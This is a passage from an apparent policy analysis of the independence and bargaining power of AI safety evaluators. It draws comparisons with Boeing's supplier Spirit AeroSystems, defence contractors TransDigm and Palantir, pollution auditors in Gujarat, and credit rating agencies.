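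Spirit AeroSystems tried to find other customers, and Boeing's share of its revenue fell from 83 per cent in 2010 to 56 per cent in 2021. But part of that fall happened because Boeing was building so few aircraft. As production recovered, Boeing's share rose again, to 64 per cent in 2023 (Spirit AeroSystems, 2024). A safety vendor could similarly overestimate its independence in a year when the lab that is its main customer bought little.

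In October 2023, Boeing made its own concession by agreeing to pay more for Spirit's 787 parts in exchange for lower prices on 737 parts later. Spirit then made a $59 million profit in the fourth quarter. Aviation Week's *SPIRIT AEROSYSTEMS* attributes this to two accounting changes related to the 787, in which Spirit reversed $205.6 million of expected contract losses and a $155 million liability. Without them, Spirit would have lost about $300 million that quarter, ignoring tax. Boeing probably agreed to the higher prices because it couldn't build its aircraft if Spirit failed.

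### What each company did to the door plug

On 5 January 2024, an Alaska Airlines 737 lost its left door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, while climbing out of Portland, Oregon. Eight people had minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the plug was missing four bolts that should have stopped it from sliding upwards and coming loose.

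The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) lets readers separate the two companies' mistakes. Spirit installed the plug in Wichita, and the later events took place at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington.

| Date in 2023 | Who acted | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 28 July | Spirit | Finished installing the plug, with all four bolts |
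| 1 September | Boeing | Found five faulty rivets beside the plug |
| 6 September | Spirit's contractors | Recorded that they had replaced the rivets |
| 6 September | Boeing | Found that someone had "just painted over" them |
| 8 September | Spirit | Judged the damaged rivets acceptable |
| 11 September | Boeing | Rejected that judgement and required new rivets |
| By 18 September | Boeing | Opened the plug for the repair, without the required record |
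| 19 September | Unknown | Closed the plug without its bolts |
| 20 September | Boeing | Signed off the related inspection from the paperwork, without looking at the aircraft |

Spirit handled this badly. One of its suppliers had installed the faulty rivets, and Spirit's team in Renton twice signed off on work that Boeing then rejected. Spirit said the mechanic had confused the aircraft with another. The team had 20 mechanics but only two quality inspectors, and all of them were contractors.

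But Boeing contributed much more directly to the accident. Only Boeing's staff could open the plug, and they were required to create a record of doing so, which would have triggered an inspection when the plug was closed. Boeing's instructions for these records ran to more than 50 pages and had caused compliance problems for at least ten years. The one door specialist with experience of opening these plugs was on leave on both days. The NTSB did not name Spirit in any of its 35 findings. It found that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to provide adequate training, guidance and oversight, and that ineffective oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, had contributed.

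That verdict seems right. Nobody would have needed to open the plug if the rivets had been sound, but an aircraft factory has to be able to repair a few bad rivets safely. Boeing's records show 62 earlier occasions since 2018 when staff had opened or removed such a plug and created the required documents. This doesn't prove that the process usually worked, because the records would omit any undocumented openings or removals.

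### Whether low prices caused the poor quality

Boeing could specify the rivets it wanted, but it couldn't watch Spirit install every one. Much of what it paid for was careful work, which a customer can't easily judge from the finished product.

Suppose careful inspection costs a supplier 3 per fuselage. If the supplier skips it, a defect gets through that costs the buyer 10, and the supplier has to repay 2 of that. The supplier therefore gains 1 by skipping the inspection, whatever price the buyer pays for the fuselage.

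A higher price can still help by giving the supplier more to lose. Suppose skipping the inspection also creates a 10 per cent chance that the buyer will leave, taking expected future profits of 20 with it. The expected loss from skipping rises from 2 to 4, so the inspection is worthwhile. If the buyer then pushes prices down until those future profits are only 5, the expected loss falls to 2.5 and the supplier is again better off skipping the inspection.

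This is the best version of the argument that Boeing's price pressure damaged quality, but Spirit had little reason to expect Boeing to leave. In its 2006 filing, Spirit called the probability of customers changing suppliers "quite low" as long as it met their requirements. A supplier that is almost impossible to replace has little reason to be careful, even when it expects large future profits, because it is unlikely to lose them. Spirit's secure position may therefore have harmed quality as much as low prices did. The same could be true of a testing company like Irregular, which apparently kept its customers after a serious mistake.

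The timing also suggests that financial distress mattered more than price alone. Spirit was losing over half a billion dollars a year when, in 2023, defects came to light in the brackets that hold the tail fin on some 737s and in holes drilled in a rear bulkhead. A company losing that much money has a strong reason to put off spending on training and inspection. There is no direct evidence that Spirit did this because of Boeing's prices, though lower prices would have left it less money to survive the slump.

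Some of the failures look like ordinary bad management. Between October 2022 and September 2023, the FAA audited Spirit's plants 16 times to check how well Boeing controlled its supplier, and recorded 27 alleged failures to follow quality procedures. Twelve days after the accident, investigators watched a Spirit mechanic lubricate a door plug's seal with petroleum jelly, when the specification allowed dish soap. The jelly played no part in the blowout, but following the specification would have cost almost nothing.

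Airbus has also had trouble with work formerly done by Spirit. *Sektion 15 bremst A350-Hochlauf weiter aus* (2026), a German trade report, says that a central fuselage section from a US plant was still holding back production of the Airbus A350 in November 2026. This shows that the problems went beyond work for Boeing. It doesn't rule out price pressure as a cause, since Airbus was also a powerful customer. A production bottleneck also isn't the same as a safety defect.

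Perhaps the best evidence against blaming the supplier relationship is that someone at Boeing's own factory left out the bolts. Boeing had lost many experienced workers there and hired people with no manufacturing background, without properly assessing the risk.

### Whether Spirit changed Boeing

Spirit had more bargaining power than almost any safety vendor, but there is little evidence that Spirit used it to change how Boeing worked. Its clearest success, the 2023 agreement, was about money, as we would expect from Stigler's objection to countervailing power.

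The strongest example of technical influence came after the accident. Spirit owned the design of the door plug, so Boeing worked with Spirit on a safer version. The new design adds two devices that hold the plug in place even if the bolts are missing, and workers can't fit the cabin's side panels until those devices are engaged. It also attaches the bolts to cords, so a removed bolt hangs in plain view. In May 2025, Boeing expected to start using the design on new aircraft in 2026. The NTSB's account doesn't establish who proposed the redesign, so Spirit may have supplied the idea or only the engineering.

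Boeing imposed most of the other changes on Spirit. It added inspections in Wichita, began requiring approval before a fuselage could ship, and tested the competence of suppliers' mechanics who did structural work at its sites. At Boeing itself, new members of the door team now have to perform each task ten times under supervision, and an aircraft can't move to the next stage with important work unfinished unless Boeing assesses the risk and plans for it. Boeing made these changes after the accident, and after the FAA demanded a comprehensive plan. The FAA also stopped Boeing from expanding 737 MAX production, which gave it a stronger reason to act than any request from Spirit could have.

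Spirit's former operations may have more influence now that they belong to Boeing. Ostrower and Johnsson report in *Boeing’s former Wichita chief to play a critical role* that Sean Black, who had run the Wichita site, will lead work on how Boeing builds its next new aircraft. That role could give him a great deal of influence, but as a senior employee rather than an independent supplier.

### What Boeing got by buying Spirit back

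Knobbe Martens' *Boeing Completes Acquisition of Spirit AeroSystems with IP Divestiture* puts the price at $4.7 billion, or $8.3 billion including debt. Boeing (2025) said the purchase would support safety, quality and a more stable supply chain. The price is far above the 2005 price of $900 million, though Spirit had added factories and products since then.

Buying Spirit gave Boeing control over work it couldn't do without, but Boeing's accounts suggest that it wasn't paying mainly for valuable assets. Boeing recorded $9,997 million of goodwill on the deal. Goodwill is the amount by which the purchase price exceeds the value of the identifiable assets minus the liabilities. Here it was larger than the price itself, which means that Boeing valued Spirit's liabilities above its identifiable assets.

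Boeing underestimated the cost of the contracts it took over from Spirit, even though it had dealt with Spirit every day for twenty years and had 17 months between announcing the deal and completing it. In September 2026, it expected the contracts to cost $455 million more than it had estimated, an increase of 43 per cent, according to *Boeing rechnet mit deutlich höheren Kosten für Spirit-Übernahme*.

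Ownership has at least encouraged investment, as hold-up theory predicts. Engineering News-Record's *Boeing Plans $1B Investment in New Buildings and Renovations in Wichita, Kan* reports that Boeing plans to spend $1 billion in Wichita over three years, partly on training and production systems. An independent Spirit would have had trouble raising that money.

It is too early to tell whether ownership has improved quality. Boeing began checking fuselages in Wichita before it owned the plant, and its recovery was well under way by the time it completed the purchase in December 2025. Boeing delivered 600 aircraft that year, the most since 2018 (Boeing, 2026).

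Boeing's competitors needed protection from the deal. Airbus took over work that Spirit had done for it, in an arrangement that Bloomberg's *Boeing, Airbus Complete Deal to Split Spirit Aerosystems Assets* (2025) describes as complex. Spirit's military customers include Boeing's rivals, so Boeing set up that business, Spirit Defense, to operate independently. Spirit Defense says it has kept its customers' trust, according to Aviation Week's *Debrief*, but it has a commercial interest in saying so. A safety vendor would be harder to divide, because a small team of researchers can't work at two companies at once.

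### Why an evaluator has less power than Spirit

Boeing needed Spirit's fuselages every day to build 737s, but a lab can release a model without an outside test unless a rule forbids it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 without a formal assessment from Apollo Research. Apollo controls its own tests, much as Spirit owned the door plug design, but Boeing needed Spirit's help to redesign the plug.

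The closest match to Spirit is a vendor whose monitoring software a lab has built into its daily work. Spirit's history suggests such a vendor should settle prices and minimum standards for the product's whole life before it invests. It should also keep enough cash to survive a long fall in orders.

Evaluators have a worse quality problem than Spirit did. Boeing rejected the painted rivets because it would be held responsible for a defective aircraft, whereas a lab may be content with a flattering evaluation. An evaluator that skips a difficult test may produce the same reassuring report as one that runs it and finds nothing.

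Aviation also has investigators who don't need the manufacturer's goodwill, while METR still depends on Anthropic's for its access there. When Boeing gave reporters information about the door plug investigation without permission in June 2024, the NTSB cut off the company's access to the information the agency was still producing.

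## Suppliers to the US Department of Defense

The US Department of Defense is close to a monopsony, or sole buyer, for many weapons, yet two suppliers have got what they wanted from it. TransDigm, which makes aircraft parts, charged it very high prices. Palantir, a software company, got the Army to change how it bought an intelligence system, but had to sue to do so.

### One customer and fewer suppliers

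No private company buys guided missiles. Allied governments buy some of the same weapons as the department, but US manufacturers need their own government's permission to export them.

In 1993, with the Cold War over, deputy defense secretary William Perry told industry executives that shrinking budgets would not support all their companies. The Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022) reports that the number of aerospace and defense prime contractors, the companies that deal directly with the department, fell from 51 to five during the 1990s. The five were Lockheed Martin, Raytheon, General Dynamics, Northrop Grumman and Boeing. In several categories, most of the decline had happened by 1998.

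| Weapons | US contractors in 1990 | In 1998 | In 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Satellites | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Surface ships | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Tracked combat vehicles | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Budget cuts encourage mergers, and the department's buying pattern also drives companies out of the market. Years can pass between new programmes, and a company that loses one competition may be unable to keep its designers and factories until the next. A specialist safety vendor could have the same trouble if the labs ordered nothing from it for a year.

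According to the department's report, studies have not found a strong link between consolidation and the price of weapons programmes, even though fewer sellers should mean higher prices. This may be because the department doesn't rely only on competition to keep prices down. When it has to buy from a single source, it tries to set a fair price from the expected cost of production plus a regulated profit, as *An Economic Framework for Analyzing DoD Profit Policy* (Rogerson, 1992) explains. On large contracts, the law generally requires the supplier to certify its costs.

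Sapolsky and Gholz, in *Defense Monopoly*, also doubt that concentration among contractors threatens the department's efficiency, but they think the largest firms have enough political leverage to keep the market from determining which of them survive. A safety vendor with a few dozen staff has far less leverage.

### TransDigm's power over price

TransDigm buys companies that make specialised aircraft parts. By 2017 it had acquired 60 businesses, and it estimated that 80 per cent of its sales came from products that only it supplied. About a third of its sales were to the military market, so it depended on the department much less than Spirit depended on Boeing.

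The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Review of Parts Purchased From TransDigm Group, Inc* (2019) examined 47 parts that the department bought between January 2015 and January 2017. The office, the department's internal watchdog, treated any profit above 15 per cent of cost as excessive. By that standard, TransDigm earned excess profit on 46 of the 47 parts, amounting to $16.1 million on sales of $26.2 million. Those figures imply that TransDigm's total profit was nearly twice the parts' cost of about $8.8 million.

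The department's size did not help because TransDigm was the only manufacturer of 39 of the parts. In some purchases that looked competitive, the other bidders planned to buy the parts from TransDigm and resell them. The department could refuse to pay only by going without parts it needed. At least five contracting officers, who negotiate and sign its contracts, said the need was too urgent for that.

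On small orders, these officials could ask for cost data, but the supplier could refuse. Suppliers generally had to certify their costs only on contracts above $750,000, a threshold that Congress raised to $2 million in 2018. Officials asked for cost data on 16 of the 47 contracts reviewed in detail, and TransDigm refused 15 times. It provided the data only on the one contract where the law required it to, and its profit on that contract was 11 per cent.

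Between April 2012 and January 2017, the department gave TransDigm 4,942 contracts worth $471 million, an average of about $95,000 each. Although the department was a very large customer, it bargained like thousands of small ones. An AI lab could make the same mistake if its teams bought a vendor's tool separately.

Inside Government Contracts' *When Compliance Is Not Enough* (2019) points out that both sides had followed the rules, but TransDigm repaid the $16.1 million anyway, according to Inside Defense. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Business Model for TransDigm Group Inc* (2021) then found at least another $20.8 million in excess profit on 150 contracts. More than 95 per cent of the contracts the department awarded TransDigm between January 2017 and June 2019 were below the threshold for certified costs.

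BloombergQuint's *TransDigm Faulted at Pentagon for $21 Million in Excess Profits* reports TransDigm's reply that the 2021 audit showed no wrongdoing and that measuring profit against cost instead of revenue was misleading. The highest profit in the 2019 review was 4,451 per cent of cost, which sounds much larger than the equivalent figure of about 98 per cent of revenue, but both mean that almost the whole price was profit. A better objection is that 15 per cent may be too strict a limit because, as Rogerson notes, government accounting leaves out some real costs of production. That could justify a profit of 20 or 30 per cent of cost, but hardly one of several thousand per cent.

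TransDigm had power over price but not over how the department operated. Nothing in either audit suggests that it changed how the department designed, flew or maintained its aircraft, or that it wanted to. The main change the department sought in response was more power to demand cost data, which would have hurt TransDigm. It asked Congress for this power in two proposals for the 2021 defence bill, but neither made it into the law.

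A safety vendor with the only good monitoring tool could likewise charge a lab far more than the tool cost to make, without improving the lab's safeguards beyond what the tool itself provides.

The department's watchdog got more cost data from TransDigm than its buyers did. According to the second audit, officials had asked for cost data on 26 parts and received it for two, while the auditors obtained it for 152 of the 153 contracts. The auditors did not need TransDigm's parts, and members of Congress had asked for the audit, so it would have been much more awkward for TransDigm to refuse them.

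### Palantir's suit against the Army

Palantir's success depended on the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994, which requires agencies to buy commercial products where practicable instead of ordering custom ones. Before inviting bids on a sizeable contract, an agency must research the market. It must then determine whether a commercial product meets its needs, could meet them if modified, or would meet them if the agency reasonably adjusted its requirements.

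Some soldiers found the Army's system for combining and analysing battlefield intelligence too hard to use, and in 2014 the Army began planning a replacement. Palantir already sold Gotham, a platform for combining data from many sources, to the Marine Corps and other agencies. Palantir repeatedly told the Army that it could buy the core of the new system instead of developing it.

According to the Federal Circuit's decision in *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States* (2018), a study the Army commissioned in 2014 recommended starting from commercial products, and an Army analysis in July 2015 found a mixture of commercial and custom software preferable. But that same month, the Army's market research report concluded, with almost no explanation, that the Army could not buy the system as a commercial product. In December, the Army invited companies to bid on developing the system.

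Palantir first protested to the Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog that hears complaints about federal contracts, and lost. It sued on 30 June 2016, and the Army produced a justification for its decision the next day. The Court of Federal Claims ruled for Palantir in *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States* (2016), an opinion filed that November. The court barred the Army from awarding the contract until the Army had complied with the 1994 law.

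The Federal Circuit, an appeals court, upheld the ruling in September 2018 because the Army had ruled out commercial products without rationally using its own research. The law does not require an agency to write down its decision about commercial products, but the judges needed enough of an explanation to check that it was rational. The Federal Circuit did not decide that Palantir's product was the best, and neither court ordered the Army to buy it.

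The Army had changed its approach before the appeal was over. In March 2018 it chose both Palantir and Raytheon to supply commercial systems for a first phase, under a ten-year contract worth up to $876 million (Defense One, *Army announces long-awaited DCGS contract*, 2018). Soldiers tried both products, and the companies revised them in response. A year later the Army picked Palantir's. The Los Angeles Times' *Palantir wins bid to build Army intelligence system* (2019) contrasts this with the traditional method, in which the government uses a detailed list of requirements to choose a company before it has a product to test.

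Palantir's lawsuit against the Army is stronger evidence of influence than almost anything available about AI labs. The Army's original plan is on record, a court order blocked it, and the Army then bought in a different way. But C4ISRNET's *The Army turns to a former legal opponent* recounts that members of Congress had also attacked the old system for years, and that the Army's chief of staff said in spring 2016 that it might be time to look at other options. The Army might eventually have changed its approach without the suit. However, its bidding process was still going ahead when Palantir sued, and the government later appealed the ruling, so the suit probably at least sped up the change.

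There is less evidence that the case changed other agencies. Arnold & Porter's *The Federal Circuit Addresses Commercial Item* (2018) says that agencies often still used non-commercial methods to buy things readily available on the market, 24 years after Congress told them not to. But the department's own figures show that commercial products have made up more than 88 per cent of new awards since 2011. These could both be true if the awards include many routine purchases. The high share came before Palantir's suit, so the suit can't explain it.

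Palantir was well placed to sue because it had customers outside the Army and enough money for a long case. If the Army had excluded it from the next competition in retaliation, it could have gone back to court. Even so, more than three years passed between the Army's call for bids and its choice of Palantir. If a safety vendor took that long to win a dispute with a lab, the lab would have released several generations of models in the meantime.

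Palantir now has a much larger role. It and BAE Systems shared an $823 million contract for the next phase, according to Bloomberg Government's *Palantir, BAE Share $823M Contract Award with Army*. In July 2025 the Army merged 75 contracts into a single agreement that lets the department buy up to $10 billion of Palantir's products over a period of up to ten years (U.S. Army, 2025). The $10 billion is a ceiling and doesn't commit the Army to any purchases.

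The agreement includes volume discounts, so the Army is at least bargaining as one large customer, which the department failed to do with TransDigm. But the agreement may also make Palantir harder to replace. Suppliers of commercial products don't have to certify their costs, and the department warned in its 2022 report that relying on such products can leave it without the technical data and rights it needs to switch suppliers. Palantir could gain some of TransDigm's power over price, though there is no evidence here that it has overcharged the Army.

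### Research costs and prizes

A company that designs a weapon for the department may have nobody else to sell it to. *Independent Research and Development* (2015) explains that such companies can't easily recover their research costs in the ordinary way. The department encourages them to do the research anyway by offering the winner profitable production contracts and by repaying part of each company's research spending, whether it wins or loses.

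In *Profit Regulation of Defense Contractors and Prizes for Innovation*, the economist William Rogerson (1989) described the production contracts as prizes. He argued that the department has to let companies earn more than a normal return on production, because companies look for good ideas in the hope of earning that profit. Using stock-market data, he estimated the value of the prizes on twelve major aerospace projects and found that they were large.

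Dominy, Arnold and colleagues (2013) explain where the profit comes from in *The Mechanisms and Value of Competition*. Companies compete for a contract to develop a weapon. If development succeeds, the winner gets a series of fixed-price contracts to produce it, often for many years. Suppose the department agrees to pay 100 for each missile and the company cuts its cost from 90 to 80. The company's profit per missile rises from 10 to 20 and stays there until the department learns of the saving and negotiates a lower price. A longer study by IDA, the institute that published Dominy and colleagues' work, finds nothing improper in this extra profit on the part of either the company or the department.

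The department let contractors include research of their own choosing in the overheads they charged it, up to a ceiling negotiated in advance. *Government Subsidies to Private Military R&D Investment* (Lichtenberg, 1988) used data from 1985 and 1986 on about 275 contractors. Nearly all of them spent more than the ceiling, so an extra dollar of research was not repaid that year, but companies that spent more got higher ceilings in later years. Lichtenberg estimated that the department eventually paid about 41 cents of each extra dollar that contractors spent on research and on preparing bids.

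The department can encourage research by repaying part of its cost or by offering a larger prize. Suppose three equally good companies each spend 10 on research to compete for one contract. Each has a one in three chance of winning, so the prize must be worth at least 30. If the department repays 40 per cent of the research, each company risks only 6, and a prize of 18 is enough. The department pays 30 in both cases, since the repayments come to 12. But with repayment a losing company is down 6 instead of 10, which could decide whether a small one can afford to compete. Lichtenberg suggests that sharing risk may be why the department uses both methods.

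A lab could copy this to get work that no other customer would pay for, such as a monitor designed around its own internal systems. It could repay several vendors for part of their development costs and promise the best one a multi-year contract. Vendors would then have less reason to fear hold-up.

The department's experience also suggests some problems with copying its approach. *Independent Research and Development* describes a dispute over whether the department should more closely oversee the research it repays contractors for. Critics feared that closer oversight would make the research less independent and discourage promising ideas. The repaid research counts as the contractor's own spending when the department later negotiates rights to the technology, so the department may help pay for a design and still lack the right to let another company make it.

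The prizes may also have become less effective. Microeconomic Insights' *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement* reports that the prime contractors' share of patents fell although their market share did not. Patents measure innovation imperfectly, but a company with only one or two rivals has less reason to spend heavily on winning.

Prizes work only if the supplier can still lose them. Dominy and colleagues stress that the department must be able to cut its order, cancel the programme or bring in a second manufacturer. This threat helps a buyer that wants a weapon that works, and it would help a lab that wants a good monitor. But it could do harm by discouraging an evaluator from reporting bad news. An evaluator could safely compete for a prize only if someone other than the lab decided who won it.

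### Constraints on the department that a lab mostly escapes

Procurement law gave Palantir a claim it could enforce. Apollo Research would have no comparable claim if OpenAI built its own monitor without looking at Apollo's Watcher. A lab can generally choose its vendors for any reason, and any legal duties it has to test its models are separate from how it treats a vendor it turned down. It also doesn't have to give a court a record of what it considered, so outsiders may never learn that it rejected a better product.

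The department spends public money, so Congress has reason to ask how the department chooses its suppliers and what it pays them. Three members of Congress wrote to the Inspector General about TransDigm in 2017, and the two audits that followed described in detail how the department's rules had failed. Anthropic, by contrast, could refuse when a British parliamentary committee asked it for the evidence missing from METR's report.

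The department also has a long-term interest in keeping several suppliers in business. It reviews mergers between them and can ask the antitrust agencies to block one that would leave it with too little choice. A lab may want good evaluators to survive too, but it loses much less if one closes, and it can acquire a vendor itself.

These constraints do not guarantee good decisions. The courts made the Army consider commercial products properly, but it could still have rejected them if it had given good reasons. A similar duty on labs to consider outside testing might improve their paperwork without leading to more testing.

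Procurement rules can also protect a supplier at the buyer's expense. The department's officials could not make TransDigm disclose its costs on small orders, and they had to follow pricing methods that failed to reveal the excess profit. A lab could require cost data in every contract, or have its own engineers build a substitute for an overpriced tool. It is therefore freer than the department to resist a vendor that overcharges, and also to ignore one that offers a better product or reports an unwelcome finding.

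## Pollution auditors and credit rating agencies

Under a client-pays model, the party being assessed chooses and pays its assessor, as Anthropic does with Accenture. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers took that choice away from a group of factories and paid their pollution auditors from a common fund, and false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent. Credit rating agencies adopted the client-pays model in the 1970s, when they began charging the companies whose bonds they rated, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) then gave higher ratings.

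Both cases suggest it would help if AI labs didn't choose their own evaluators. The Gujarat scheme would be hard to copy, though, because it relied on dozens of similar auditors and an agreed way to check their work.

### What the factories were buying

Since 1996, Gujarat has required many of its most polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that the plants hired and paid their own auditors and that hardly anyone checked the auditors' work, although the rules looked strict. An audit firm could serve the same plant for only three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports.

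Audit prices were so low that many auditors evidently weren't taking all the readings they reported. Plants paid about $480 on average for an audit, but most of them made textiles, and a proper audit of a textile plant cost about $800.

To check the auditors' readings, the researchers sent engineering colleges to measure the same pollutants again. Auditors reported airborne particles above the legal limit at 7 per cent of plants, while the colleges found them above it at 59 per cent. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' figures fell between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, where a plant would pass without looking suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

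### The experiment and its results

Duflo and colleagues worked with Gujarat's pollution regulator in 2009 and 2010 on 473 plants around the state's two largest cities. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a new four-part system and left the other 240 under the old one.

| Part of the new system | How it worked | Evidence that it mattered by itself |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random assignment | The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to use it | None |
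| Fixed fee from a central fund | Auditors got about $900 for each audit, whatever they found | None |
| Repeat checks | Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20 per cent of readings | Tentative: at plants under the old system, firms reported more accurately after a surprise check |
| Bonus for accuracy, in the second year only | Pay ranged from about $700 to $1,050, depending on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks | Suggestive: reported pollution jumped when the bonus began |

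Under the new system, only about 5 per cent of readings falsely showed compliance. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit when the researchers had assigned and paid them. The low rate therefore wasn't due to the new system attracting more honest firms.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) about six months after the last audits. This result is less certain than the one on false reports, because capping the most extreme readings shrinks the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the reduction was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

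The dirtiest plants risked the most from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities more than 70 per cent of the time when it found pollution more than ten times the limit, but less than 10 per cent of the time when pollution was less than one and a half times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part of the system separately, so nobody knows what random assignment would have achieved alone. They argue that the parts depend on each other. Plants that could choose among auditors charging the same fee would still choose a lenient one, and an assigned auditor whose readings nobody checked could invent them and keep the fee, or take a bribe. The evidence on the bonus is only suggestive. Every auditor under the new system became eligible for it at once, so something else that changed that year could explain the jump.

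The regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and repeat checks in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which supported the research. The effect may fade if the checkers eventually start colluding with the auditors, a risk that Duflo and colleagues point out.

### When bond issuers began to pay

A credit rating is a grade for how likely a borrower is to repay. A company that sells bonds, called the issuer, generally pays less interest if its rating is higher. Moody's began charging issuers for ratings in 1970, while its rival S&P kept charging investors until 1974.

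Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds. When only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds that gave S&P a greater conflict of interest, either because it could expect a larger fee or because the issuer's credit was weaker.

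Ratings rose by about a fifth of a category on average, which Jiang and colleagues estimate saved an issuer $51,000 a year in interest in 1974. This bias was mild compared with the invented readings in Gujarat.

Higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate. An issuer that pays an agency may give it more confidential information. Some evidence suggests that agencies became better at predicting default, relative to investor-paid ones, after they switched to charging issuers. Similarly, an AI evaluator with a close relationship to a lab usually learns more. If labs stopped paying evaluators and shared less with them as a result, the evaluators might become more independent but less well informed.

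Payers other than the company being assessed have preferences too. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes an experiment in which clients' investment positions biased participants' ratings. Similarly, an evaluator whose donors fear advanced AI might lean towards alarming conclusions. METR's donors may well have such fears, but METR has so far mostly agreed with labs that their current models pose little risk.

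### Rating shopping

Having clients pay their own evaluators does more damage when the clients can compare offers. In rating shopping, an issuer finds out what grade each agency would give and hires the one that promises the highest. Al Franken, then a US senator, explained in the speech *Credit Rating Agencies* (Franken, 2013) how this contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. Banks were selling securities backed by risky home loans and wanted the top grade, triple-A. If Moody's refused, the bank could go to S&P or Fitch. One S&P official emailed about adjusting the agency's rating criteria "because of the ongoing threat of losing deals".

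Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes a complaint that the market in some sectors "actually penalizes quality", because issuers hire whichever agency requires the least investor protection for the top rating.

Shopping for ratings inflates them even if every agency is honest. Suppose each agency is equally likely to rate a security correctly, one grade too high or one grade too low. An issuer that uses a single agency gets an accurate grade on average. If it asks three such agencies and publishes only the best grade, that grade will be too high 70 per cent of the time, and on average it will be two thirds of a grade too high.

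More competition can therefore make ratings worse. Moody's and S&P dominated the industry until Fitch became a serious competitor. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that as competition from Fitch increased, ratings from Moody's and S&P rose, matched investors' view of risk less closely and became worse at predicting default. Other changes in the same period may have contributed, but people who called for more competition had hoped for the opposite result.

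### Whether reputation keeps assessors honest

*An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* notes that several papers have found that the level of ratings depends on who pays. It contrasts these findings with the common argument that a rating agency's whole business depends on investors' trust, so no single fee is worth a dishonest rating.

Reputation does seem to help under some conditions. S&P didn't raise its ratings on bonds where it had little to gain. In an earlier draft of their paper, *Reputation and competition* (2009), Becker and Milbourn suggest that reputation works better when new agencies can't easily enter the market, because an established agency can then expect large profits for as long as investors trust it. Even in Gujarat, there was some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more, though this evidently wasn't enough to keep most of the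 market honest.

Concern for their reputations did little to stop credit rating agencies from overrating mortgage securities. Two years before the collapse, an S&P official wrote in an email of hoping that everyone would be "wealthy and retired by the time this house of cards falters". Staff who expect to leave before anyone discovers their mistakes have little reason to protect their agency's long-term reputation.

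The agencies didn't lose their market afterwards, either. At the end of 2011, Moody's, S&P and Fitch still issued about 91 per cent of ratings on structured finance products, the category that includes mortgage securities. According to Franken, when the Justice Department sued S&P over its ratings, S&P cited an earlier ruling that its claims to be independent and objective were "mere puffery", or advertising nobody should take seriously. The judge let the case proceed anyway.

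### Why the United States didn't assign raters

In 2010, Franken and Roger Wicker, a Republican senator, proposed a board that would choose which agency gave each structured product its first rating. The board would sit under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, and most of its members would represent investors. It would assign work based on each agency's capacity and expertise and, over time, its record of accuracy, which would give agencies a reason to get ratings right.

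The Senate voted by a large majority to add the plan to the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US response to the financial crisis. But negotiators from the two houses of Congress replaced it with a two-year study, the Star Tribune reported. The final law allowed the SEC to set up an assignment system if it thought one was necessary. In that case, the agency had to use the senators' plan unless it found a better one.

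The SEC's study, published in December 2012, set out the advantages and disadvantages of each option without choosing one, and a public discussion the following May didn't settle the matter. In 2022, a House committee was still drafting a bill, the *Commercial Credit Rating Reform Act*, to create such a board (House Financial Services Committee, 2022).

Opponents had some reasonable objections. *Credit Rating Agencies* (2012), a report by GAO, the congressional watchdog, reviewed the public comments sent to the SEC and found that slightly more letters opposed every alternative way of paying agencies than supported the senators' plan. Critics worried about the cost and about replacing one set of conflicts of interest with another. At the 2013 discussion, an S&P representative warned that government assignment could slow markets. In International Business Times' *Senate Wall Street reform bill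 hits credit raters*, a market strategist doubted that a board would stop agencies from following each other.

None of this shows that the existing system was better. The plan probably failed mainly because Congress let the SEC do nothing, and because supporters had no trial to cite. GAO identified seven alternative payment models, but nobody had put any into practice. Gujarat's regulator, by contrast, had results from its own plants when it approved the new system.

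The SEC also tried a milder remedy, requiring issuers to share the data behind their ratings so other agencies could publish unpaid ratings of the same products. By the time of the SEC's study, this had produced only one or two ratings. Troy Paredes, an SEC commissioner, noted that publishing an unsolicited negative rating might not be the best way to win business from issuers. AI evaluators that hope for access to a lab's next model have a similar reason not to volunteer criticism.

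### How far the lessons apply to AI

AI labs can shop for evaluators. A lab could ask several for private findings and publish the most favourable, or hire one that specialises in a risk on which the lab's model does well. There is no public evidence that labs have done this deliberately, but strict confidentiality terms would make it hard to detect. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms to prevent it, and warn that competition for labs' contracts could reduce audits to "rubber stamping". They also want the number of auditors to grow quickly. Becker and Milbourn's results suggest that this could backfire if labs still choose their own auditors, because each new one would give them another option.

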